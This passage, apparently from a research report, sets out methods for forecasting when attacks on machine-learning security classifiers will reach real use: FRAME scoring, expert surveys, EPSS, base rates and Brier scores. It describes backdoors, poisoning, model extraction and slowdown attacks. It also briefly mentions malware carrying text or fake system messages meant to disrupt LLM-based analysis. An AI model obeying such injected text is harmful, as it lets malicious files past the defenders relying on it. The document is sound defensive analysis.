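No backdoor made the top five for the email filter, so every backdoor scored 4.47 or less. The difference between the systems is plausible if the network software regularly retrains on data from users' devices. But in the description a language model wrote for the third email attack, the filter might also retrain on emails the attacker sent, which could let in a backdoor too. Shapira and colleagues kept the owners' answers confidential, so outsiders can't check why backdoors scored lower for the email filter.

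The evaluation measured whether people agreed with FRAME's rankings. Developers and researchers who worked with each system filled in the questionnaire and later said whether they agreed with the top-ranked attacks. Three specialists in adversarial machine learning then discussed each ranking and gave the method an average of 9 out of 10. Everyone had seen FRAME's answer before giving their opinion, and nobody measured its accuracy by comparing the rankings with later attacks. Evasion by testing variants ranked near the top for almost every system, so the specialists might have rated a fixed list that always started with it nearly as highly.

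The specialists recommended adding one question, about how many queries an attack needs, because monitoring may make attacks that use many queries easier to detect.

FRAME can also recalculate an attack's score after the owner adds a defence, but it seems to count success rates twice. It multiplies the old score, which already includes a success rate, by the attack's success rate against the defended model. If a defence cuts a digital attack's success rate from 60% to 30%, the attack's score should halve, from 6 to 3. FRAME's formula gives 6 × 0.3 = 1.8, which makes the defence look better than it is.

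With these corrections, FRAME could help an owner decide what to test first. It can't predict when an attack will arrive, since its calculation includes neither time nor the number of interested attackers.

### Asking experts

Experts can consider factors that are hard to put in a formula, such as what currently interests criminals. Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues (2021), in *The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations*, divided the steps of a typical intrusion among five academic groups, who searched the literature for ways AI could help an attacker. This produced a list of 33 capabilities. To rank these capabilities, the researchers surveyed experts from academia, industry and government, including people at Microsoft, IBM, Airbus and Huawei.

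According to the survey, 24 of the 33 capabilities were significant threats. Evasion of intrusion detection ranked last among the 24. Mirsky and colleagues thought this was probably because attackers can't get the training data. It still ranked above the other nine capabilities, so the result doesn't mean that experts dismissed it.

Impersonation ranked as the top threat overall because people in industry and academics both put it second. People in industry worried most about AI being used for reverse engineering and the loss of intellectual property, while academics worried most about fooling fingerprint and face recognition. The academics may have known more about biometric attacks because so many papers cover them. If so, their ranking partly repeats the extrapolation from images.

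A ranking of "offensive AI" also covers much more than attacks on classifiers. *Exploiting AI for Attacks* (Schröer, Pajola and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes adversarial AI, which exploits weaknesses in AI systems, from offensive AI, which uses AI to attack any kind of target. Mirsky and colleagues included both. A deepfake phone call to an employee could therefore rank above a backdoor even if no expert had considered whether the backdoor would work.

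*SoK* (Schröer et al., 2024) draws on a wider range of evidence, applying one set of criteria to 95 research papers, 38 briefings from security conferences, a survey of 549 people and the opinions of 12 experts. Comparing these sources can reveal a threat that one group has overlooked. But the survey participants varied in background and expertise, so the sample's size alone doesn't make their answers a reliable forecast of attacks on malware detectors.

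Expert judgements can also go out of date quickly. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) quotes Mirsky and colleagues' conclusion that AI was not mature enough to carry out attacks without human supervision. That conclusion was about the technology of the time, so a forecaster should not apply it to later systems.

Even a forecast with a deadline can be impossible to score. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) cites a survey at the Black Hat security conference in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. The figure is the share of people who said yes, not a probability. "Use AI" is also unclear, since it could mean anything from writing one email to running a whole intrusion. According to the report, the only publicly disclosed uses at the time were experiments by well-meaning researchers.

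Eight years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence that attackers, including some linked to states, were using AI in real operations. It also warns that incident reports and threat intelligence rarely allow a trend to be confidently attributed to AI, because something else may have caused it. The Black Hat forecast may have been premature, or attackers may have been using AI undetected, but the question was too vague to tell which.

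A better survey would ask each expert for the probability of a specific event by a specific date, and say in advance what evidence would count. Researchers could then compare the answers with what happened and give more weight to experts with good records.

### Predicting from past exploits

Attack forecasts already exist for software flaws. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit each publicly catalogued flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST updates these estimates daily.

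The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) learns from records of past exploitation attempts, which security companies collect with network sensors. Its predictors include the flaw's age, the vendor, the type of flaw, and whether anyone has published working exploit code or added the flaw to a scanning tool. Its developers have found evidence of exploitation for only about one published flaw in 20. The share varies with the period and the sensors, but a forecaster who knows nothing else about a flaw should start with a low probability.

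In an invented example, attackers exploit 50 of 1,000 flaws, and the predictor is whether exploit code is public. It is public for 30 of the 50 exploited flaws and 95 of the other 950. A company that fixes only the 125 flaws with public code fixes 60% of the exploited flaws, and 24% of its repairs (30 of 125) are for exploited flaws. Fixing 125 flaws at random would cover about six of the exploited ones. After the 30 days, the company can check its choices against what the sensors recorded.

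EPSS relies on sensors that miss many attempts aimed at a single victim and may not recognise an exploit that has no signature yet, so a flaw can look unexploited when it has been attacked. EPSS also estimates the probability of exploitation anywhere, not the probability that a particular company will be attacked.

EPSS can already cover exploits of machine learning software, one of the gaps in the 2021 survey. The two LiteLLM flaws that attackers exploited in 2026 have ordinary catalogue numbers, so a forecaster can treat them like any other software flaws.

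No comparable data exists on evasion, poisoning or backdoors, and no network of sensors counts evasive files by technique. Attempts to exploit a software flaw are easier to count because the flaw affects known versions of a known product and the attempts often have a recognisable form. An evasive file may work against several detectors, stop working after one is retrained, and look just like a file made by random changes.

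The existing collections are also far too small. Of the ten reports that Krawczyk and colleagues found in the AI Vulnerability Database, five are from 2022, three from 2023 and two from 2025. One of the 2025 reports isn't about an attack but about a language model that rated a neutral sentence about filming in a country differently depending on the country. The database also focuses on how developers build models and doesn't cover models in use, but an attack can reach stage 4 only against a model in use.

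Statistical forecasts work better for cyber incidents in general. Krawczyk and colleagues cite a study that counted 11,497 incidents between October 2023 and March 2025, and a forecast of 1,782 to 2,080 per quarter through 2026. The earlier count averages about 1,916 per quarter, so the forecast largely continues the recent rate. This is reasonable for events that happen thousands of times a year, but the same method would always predict zero for an attack with no recorded cases.

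Pooling all the techniques would not help much either. If researchers listed 40 combinations of technique and target, and 5% of them arrived, they would have only two arrivals to learn from. Almost any property those two shared would look like a predictor.

### Will anyone document a backdoor in a malware detector?

The methods are easiest to compare on a single question: will anyone publish evidence by the end of 2028 that a real attacker planted a backdoor in a deployed malware detector?

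| Method | Its answer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation from images | Expect backdoors in security, since researchers have demonstrated them on images | A date, a probability, and a reason for criminals to use them |
| FRAME | A lower priority than evasion for the one email filter tested | Other detectors, the number of interested attackers, and time |
| Expert ranking | No direct answer, though evasion of intrusion detection ranked last among the significant threats | A question about backdoors in malware detectors |
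| Statistical prediction | No answer, because there are no recorded cases | A large set of comparable attacks, including ones that never arrived |

The four answers are compatible. A backdoor can be a likely subject for research, a low priority for one mail filter and a crime that nobody has documented. Averaging the answers would make no sense, but the methods can be used together. Extrapolation suggests a candidate attack, and a questionnaire like FRAME's shows which detectors are exposed to it. Experts can then estimate the probability that attackers will use it, starting from the low share of known techniques that attackers adopt.

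The one-in-20 figure for software flaws can't serve as an estimate for backdoors, because it counts attempts that sensors detected, and a successful backdoor may produce nothing for sensors to detect. The figure still shows that attackers ignore most of their opportunities.

All four methods also leave out the probability of discovery. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an attacker plants a backdoor by the deadline and, if so, a 10% chance that someone finds it and publishes the evidence in time. The probability of a documented case is then 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%. A forecaster whose prediction will be scored on public evidence should give 2%, although a vendor deciding whether to check its training data needs the 20% figure.

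### Which early signs are informative

A forecast should change when new evidence appears. The size of the change depends on how much more often the sign appears before attacks that arrive than in cases where no attack follows:

new odds = old odds × (share of arrivals with the sign / share of non-arrivals with the sign).

A probability of 5% equals odds of 1 to 19. If a public tool exists before 90% of arrivals but also in 60% of cases where nothing arrives, the odds rise to 1.5 to 19, or about 7%. The other rows also start from 5%, and all the shares are invented.

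| Sign | Before arrivals | Without an arrival | Probability if seen | Probability if not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tool | 90% | 60% | 7% | 1% |
| Deployed target with open access | 60% | 20% | 14% | 3% |
| Incident against a similar target | 20% | 2% | 34% | 4% |
| Criminal trade in the technique | 30% | 1% | 61% | 4% |

Public tools are weak evidence that an attack will come next, because researchers release them for almost every attack. Mirsky and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that an attacker didn't need to be an expert, since open-source libraries already offered many of the attacks. Most of these libraries alter images or lists of numbers. A tool that turns malware into a working, evasive version would be stronger evidence, because it would remove the step that usually stops an image attack from carrying over to cyber security. The absence of even basic software would be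 a good reason to lower the forecast.

Open access matters because it lets attackers practise. Mirsky and colleagues expected AI to help attackers most in the early steps of an intrusion, when they can still train and test their own models in a setting they control. Magika's published parameters let outsiders practise against part of Gmail's scanning. For a backdoor, the equivalent of open access is a way to add to the training data. But anyone has been able to upload files to VirusTotal for years, so a forecast made today should already account for that. News that a major vendor had started training automatically on unchecked uploads would be a reason to raise the forecast.

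Criminal trade is stronger evidence because someone expects to make money from the technique. Examples would include a service that sells files made to evade a named detector, or a seller who offers to get chosen files into a vendor's training data. An advertisement alone is weak evidence, since criminals also cheat each other. Repeat customers, or a sample bought and tested by an investigator, would make it far more convincing.

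The first incident of an attack comes too late to forecast the attack's arrival, but it can help predict whether the attack will spread or reach a similar target. The false spam reports to Gmail show that criminals will try to corrupt training data when it takes little effort, which makes poisoning of other security classifiers somewhat more likely. These reports are weaker evidence about backdoors, which take more work to plant and use.

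The signs often appear together, so a forecaster shouldn't treat each one as independent evidence. In the invented example, multiplying the effects of a public tool and criminal trade gives a probability of 70%. But if sellers of the technique always package the public tool, finding the tool adds no evidence beyond the trade itself, and the probability should stay at 61%.

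## Scoring the 2021 forecasts and making a new one

The survey by Rosenberg and colleagues listed five gaps, and enough time has passed to check them against events. The gaps came without dates or probabilities, so scoring each one requires working out its claim, how things stood when the March 2021 version appeared, and what has changed in the five and a half years since.

Only two entries are outright predictions. Rosenberg and colleagues believed it was "only a matter of time" before sponge examples reached cyber security. They also predicted that the move from altered feature values to end-to-end attacks "will also be seen in the cyber security domain". The other three describe attacks not yet seen in cyber security and leave the reader to infer that they will come. Backdoors "have not been applied yet in the cyber security domain", model extraction has "only been conducted against image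 recognition models", and exploits of machine learning software "have not been demonstrated against malware classifiers".

### Gaps that had already closed

The statements about backdoors and model extraction were already wrong when the March 2021 version appeared. Severi and colleagues had posted their backdoor attack on malware detectors in March 2020. They wrote that nobody had investigated backdoors in malware classification, so the gap probably did exist for malware until their paper.

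Rosenberg and colleagues also contradicted their own table of attacks on biometric systems, which includes two backdoors in face recognition, from 2017 and 2018. The trigger in the 2017 attack was an accessory that a person could wear in front of a camera. The survey covers face recognition because it controls access to protected systems, but in their list of gaps, they classed the same two attacks as work outside security.

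The statement about model extraction has a similar problem. The survey's table on spam filtering lists a 2018 attack that tried to reverse-engineer the filter as well as evade it. *Best-Effort Adversarial Approximation of Black-Box Malware Classifiers* (2020) came out nine months before the March 2021 version, and its title alone contradicts the claim. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* describes an even clearer counterexample, a 2019 DerbyCon talk in which two researchers showed how to extract training data from Proofpoint's commercial email security system and build a substitute on which an attacker could test emails. Model extraction was therefore at stage 3 against email filters by 2019.

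The survey's categories help explain the mistake. Rosenberg and colleagues sorted attacks by the attacker's goal. Someone who copies a malware detector usually wants to evade the original, so the tables list several attacks that involved copying as evasion. One of them, from 2017, trained a substitute network to fit the target detector. A reader who looked only for attacks that steal information would have missed it.

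The other two statements about the past hold up better. The one on software flaws was doubtful because of the flaw in Malheur, the research tool that groups malware by behaviour. The one on end-to-end attacks was accurate. Of the 16 attacks on network and industrial detectors in the survey's tables, only one produced a traffic file, and the researchers didn't run the altered traffic to check that it still did harm. But 10 of the 17 entries for malware detectors were already end-to-end, so the predicted trend was still to come only for networks and industrial systems.

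A list of gaps records what its authors had not found, and new papers can make it wrong before it is published. Someone who accepted this list without checking it would conclude that by 2026 backdoors had risen from nothing to stage 2 and model extraction from nothing to stage 3, and would credit the survey with predicting both. Before using such a list, a forecaster should search again for each attack listed as missing, under several names. For example, Rosenberg and colleagues call backdoors "feature-targeted" or "Trojan" attacks, and Severi and colleagues also call the trigger a "watermark".

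### The scorecard

The table uses the corrected starting points and counts only attacks on security classifiers, except where it states otherwise.

| Gap | Stage in March 2021 | Stage in October 2026 | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors in malware detectors | 2 | 2 | Severi and colleagues edited real PDF files in 2020, and no attack on a commercial detector is publicly known |
| Slowdown attacks | None | None | Known attacks are on translators, language models and vision systems |
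| Model extraction | 3 | 3 | Researchers copied an email filter in 2019 and antivirus products in 2022 and 2026 |
| Flaws in machine learning software | 2 at most | 2 at most, but 4 for other AI systems | Researchers found a flaw in Malheur in 2017, and criminals later attacked Ray and LiteLLM |
| End-to-end attacks on network detectors | 2 at most | 2 | A 2019 study produced a traffic file without testing it, and later studies altered working traffic |
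| End-to-end attacks on industrial detectors | 1 | 1 | Published attacks still alter recorded or simulated signals |

None of the five gaps clearly moved up a stage against security classifiers. The slowdown prediction hasn't come true even as a forecast of research, but it had no deadline, so it can't be marked wrong. Researchers have applied sponge attacks to other targets. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), for example, attacks spiking neural networks, which pass signals as brief pulses and can run on low-power chips.

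The stages don't capture all progress. In *Breaking the Black Box*, researchers copied the decisions of 11 antivirus products with an average agreement of 97.43%, and agreement fell by only 1.59% over seven months. On average, 83.78% of the malware they altered evaded the products. These results apply to static scans of files no larger than one megabyte, and mostly to malware that a product recognises by a few bytes. Still, they make model extraction a more practical threat than it was in 2019, though it remains at stage 3.

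Research on network detectors has moved more slowly. A few groups now alter actual traffic, but *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) still generates its attacks from two public datasets. One is NSL-KDD, which many studies in the 2021 survey used, though Rosenberg and colleagues already considered it less representative of current threats than newer data.

The number of gaps that have closed, out of five, depends on how broadly the reader interprets each one. If only attacks on security classifiers count, none have closed. If the attacks on Ray and LiteLLM also count, one has closed, because criminals now exploit the software that trains and runs models. If the alleged copying of language models happened and also counts, two have closed.

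### Gartner's 30%

Gartner, a research and consulting company, predicted that through 2022, "30% of all AI cyberattacks" would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples against AI systems. The forecast appears in *Top 10 Strategic Technology Trends for 2020* (2020), an e-book based on a list that Gartner (2019) announced on 21 October 2019.

Other versions soon appeared. Maddox (2019) quotes David Cearley, the Gartner analyst who edited the e-book, as predicting 30% of "all cyberattacks", a far larger claim. *What Is Adversarial Machine Learning?* (Hiter, 2021) repeated it. VentureBeat's *Adversarial attacks on AI models are rising* kept "AI cyberattacks" but left out the deadline. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) quoted the original accurately.

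Even the original can't be scored, because Gartner didn't define an "AI cyberattack". The term could mean an attack on an AI system or an attack that uses AI. The same page of the e-book covers both, and its example is a phishing email written to sound like the victim's mother, which doesn't target an AI system.

Invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that in one year attackers use the three techniques 10 times, attack AI systems in other ways 20 times, use AI in 970 other attacks, and carry out a million attacks in total. The three techniques then make up 33% of attacks on AI systems, 1% of attacks that involve AI in any way, and 0.001% of all attacks. The forecast is roughly right by the first measure and far too high by the other two. "Through 2022" is also unclear, since it could mean the whole period or only its last year.

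The closest available data doesn't show whether the 30% forecast was right. According to VentureBeat, Gartner found that 41% of organisations had experienced an AI security incident, and that 27% of those incidents were malicious attacks on AI infrastructure. The 27% isn't comparable with the forecast because it is a share of all incidents, including data compromises by insiders. It also doesn't show which techniques the attackers used, so it might include a thief who mined cryptocurrency on an exposed Ray server.

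The larger claim, about all cyberattacks, was almost certainly wrong. On 18 January 2023, less than three weeks after the deadline, Microsoft's *Six Security Considerations for Machine Learning Solutions* (2023) described attacks on machine learning as "not common today". Gartner's written forecast cannot be scored, but the version that Cearley gave and others repeated should be scored as wrong.

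Gartner still publishes forecasts in this form. Its headline prediction in Gartner (2025) is that by 2027, 40% of "AI data breaches" will come from the misuse of generative AI across borders. Before that deadline passes, someone should ask the company which breaches count and where it will get the total.

### Writing a question with a deadline

Suppose a security company wants to know whether slowdown attacks will finally reach its field. "Only a matter of time" gives it nothing to plan with, and nobody could ever prove it wrong. A better question is:

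*Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, will a named organisation publish evidence that a real attacker used an input built to make a deployed security classifier run much longer than usual?*

The forecasters need to agree on several definitions before they start:

- A security classifier can be a language model, if a company uses it to judge suspicious files or messages. Chatbots and translators don't count.
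- "Built to" refers to the attacker's purpose. A large file doesn't count just because it is slow to scan. *SLIFER* (2024), a study of malware detection systems, found that classification time depends strongly on file size and on emulation, which means running the program in a simulated computer. Zip bombs don't count either, because they would also slow a scanner that had no model.
- A real attacker is someone other than a researcher or an authorised tester. An anonymous upload to a scanning site is not enough.
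- The evidence must come from the product's vendor, a government agency, a court, or a security company that publishes the file's fingerprint.
- A failed attempt counts, as it does for stage 4. A separate question can ask whether the attack worked.

The forecasters should then test the question on cases they already know. Skynet, the unfinished malware from 2025, does not count because nobody knows who made it. Gaslight does not count because its fake system messages were meant to cut the analysis short. If two people disagree about either case, they should reword the question before either has a forecast to defend.

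### A base rate from five cases

A forecast should start from how often similar things have happened. With so few cases, the simple fraction can be misleading. If none of five gaps had closed, the fraction would be 0/5, which suggests that closing is impossible. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by adding two imaginary cases, one that happened and one that didn't. After s arrivals in n cases, the estimate is

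(s + 1) / (n + 2).

If one of the five gaps closed in five years, the estimate for another gap over five years is 2/7, or about 29%. The question covers only two years. If the chance is the same every year, the probability of no arrival in five years is 5/7, and the probability of an arrival in two years is

1 − (5/7)^(2/5) ≈ 0.13.

The result depends on which gaps count as closed.

| What counts | Gaps closed | Over five years | Over two years |
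|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on security classifiers only | 0 of 5 | 1/7, or 14% | 6% |
| Attacks on other AI software too | 1 of 5 | 2/7, or 29% | 13% |
| The alleged copying of language models as well | 2 of 5 | 3/7, or 43% | 20% |

The examples below start from 13% because the next step accounts for how easily attackers can reach each target. They also show the results of starting from 6%, which fits the wording of the question more closely.

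Five cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. With one arrival in five, the assumptions behind Laplace's rule give a 90% chance that the true five-year rate is between about 6% and 58%. Over two years, that range is about 3% to 29%.

The imaginary cases also strongly affect the forecast. Laplace's rule starts from a probability of 1/2 that a gap closes within five years. A more sceptical forecaster might start with one imaginary arrival in 20, similar to the share of published software flaws that attackers are known to exploit. After one arrival in five real cases, the forecast would then be (1 + 1)/(20 + 5) = 8% over five years and about 3% over two.

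The cases are not a random sample either. Rosenberg and colleagues chose attacks that they thought worth studying, and these may be more likely to arrive than the average technique. But they left out attacks that had already reached security, such as simple evasion, and those were the easiest. These two biases push in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. Closing one gap may also help close another, since a criminal group that learned to copy detectors might use the copies to plan a backdoor.

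### Adjusting for access, payoff and alternatives

The base rate is the same for all attacks, so the forecaster next adjusts for what is different about this one. As with early signs of an attack, the forecaster multiplies the odds by a number for each difference, here relative to a typical gap. The multipliers below are illustrations that come from judgement, and no dataset supports them.

An attacker who wants to slow down a language model that examines files has good access to it. Kiribuchi and colleagues note that an attacker may need only a public interface to find inputs that slow a model down, and malware authors have already put text in their programs to disrupt AI-based analysis. Access therefore gets a multiplier of 3. The payoff is poor because a delay helps only if the scanner stops its analysis and lets the file through, so payoff gets 0.5.

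Attackers also have good alternatives, such as telling the model to stop or writing malware that waits until the analysis is over. Most attackers may not need to think about models at all. In Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models*, Microsoft's Anderson contrasts more than 2,000 papers on adversarial examples with what security staff deal with, such as phishing, ransomware and passwords left in public code. The multiplier for alternatives is therefore another 0.5.

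A forecast about published evidence also depends on whether someone notices and reports the attack. The base rate comes from documented arrivals, so it already includes the average chance of that, and an adjustment is needed only if this attack is easier or harder to notice than most. Text that slows down a language model is easier to notice because it stays in the malware, where an analyst can read it, so discovery gets a multiplier of 2.

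Odds of 13 to 87 are about 0.149. The calculation is then

0.149 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 ≈ 0.224,

and odds of 0.224 equal a probability of 0.224/1.224, or about 18%.

The same steps apply to two other candidate attacks over the same two years. In the first, a real attacker trains a copy of a deployed security classifier on the classifier's outputs and uses the copy to prepare an attack. In the second, a real attacker plants a backdoor in a deployed malware detector. Both would need definitions as careful as those for the slowdown question.

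| Candidate | Access | Payoff | Alternatives | Discovery | Combined | From 13% | From 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown attack | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 18% | 9% |
| Copied security classifier | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 6% | 2% |
| Backdoor in a malware detector | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 2% | 1% |

Copying scores well for access because anyone can buy an antivirus product. But a buyer can also test malware on the product directly, and the public would probably learn of a private copy only through a leak or a police seizure. A backdoor scores well only for payoff, since one trigger can protect many malicious files from detection.

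Writing the multipliers down lets someone who disagrees change just one. If the chance of access for a slowdown attack were average, the access multiplier would be 1 and the forecast would fall from 18% to 7%. Like early signs, the multipliers can overlap. Text is easy to put in malware, which helps the slowdown attack but also the rival trick of telling the model to stop.

A question's definitions can affect the forecast more than any single multiplier. If the slowdown question excluded language models, the access multiplier might fall to 0.5, because many conventional detectors read a fixed amount of data. The discovery multiplier would fall to 1, because a strange file would be no easier to recognise than other attacks. The combined multiplier would then be 0.125 and the forecast about 2%. A news report that "slowdown attacks have reached security" could therefore support the 18% forecast,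 which includes language models, but be irrelevant to the 2% forecast, which excludes them.

### The Brier score

At the end of 2028, each question will have an answer, and the Brier score measures how close the forecast was. For a single question it is

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all questions. Lower is better, 0 is perfect, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Gartner's 30% can't go into this formula, because it is a predicted share of attacks and not the probability of an event.

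The 18% forecast scores 0.18², or about 0.03, if no slowdown attack is documented, and 0.82², or about 0.67, if one is. The next table compares the three forecasts above with three simpler approaches. In the last row, "only a matter of time" is scored as 90% for every candidate. This is a harsh reading, since Rosenberg and colleagues used the phrase for one attack and set no deadline.

| Forecast for the three questions | Score if none happens | Score if only the slowdown attack happens |
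|---|---|---|
| 18%, 6% and 2% | 0.012 | 0.225 |
| 13% for each | 0.017 | 0.264 |
| 0% for each | 0 | 0.333 |
| 90% for each | 0.810 | 0.543 |

If the three worked forecasts are right and the events are independent, there is about a 76% chance that none will happen. In that case, someone who said 0% each time would get a perfect score of 0 without having shown any skill. Over many questions, that approach does worse. If events like the slowdown attack happen 18% of the time, a forecaster who says 18% can expect an average score of about 0.148, compared with 0.18 for one who says 0%. Giving the true probability produces the best expected score, so forecasters have no reason to exaggerate.

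Telling two reasonable forecasters apart can take hundreds of questions. Suppose the true probability is always 18%, and one forecaster always says 18% while another always says 13%. The first has a better expected score by only 0.0025 per question, and luck would usually hide that difference until they had answered about 950 independent questions. A forecaster who always said 90% would usually have a clearly worse score after about five.

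A company that wants feedback well before the end of 2028 can also ask about stage 3, where results appear more often. It might ask whether researchers will publish a slowdown attack on a commercial malware detector by the end of 2027, or whether anyone will demonstrate a backdoor in a product with the vendor's permission. The scores would show whether a forecaster can judge which attacks work on real products, though good scores wouldn't prove that the forecaster understands criminals.
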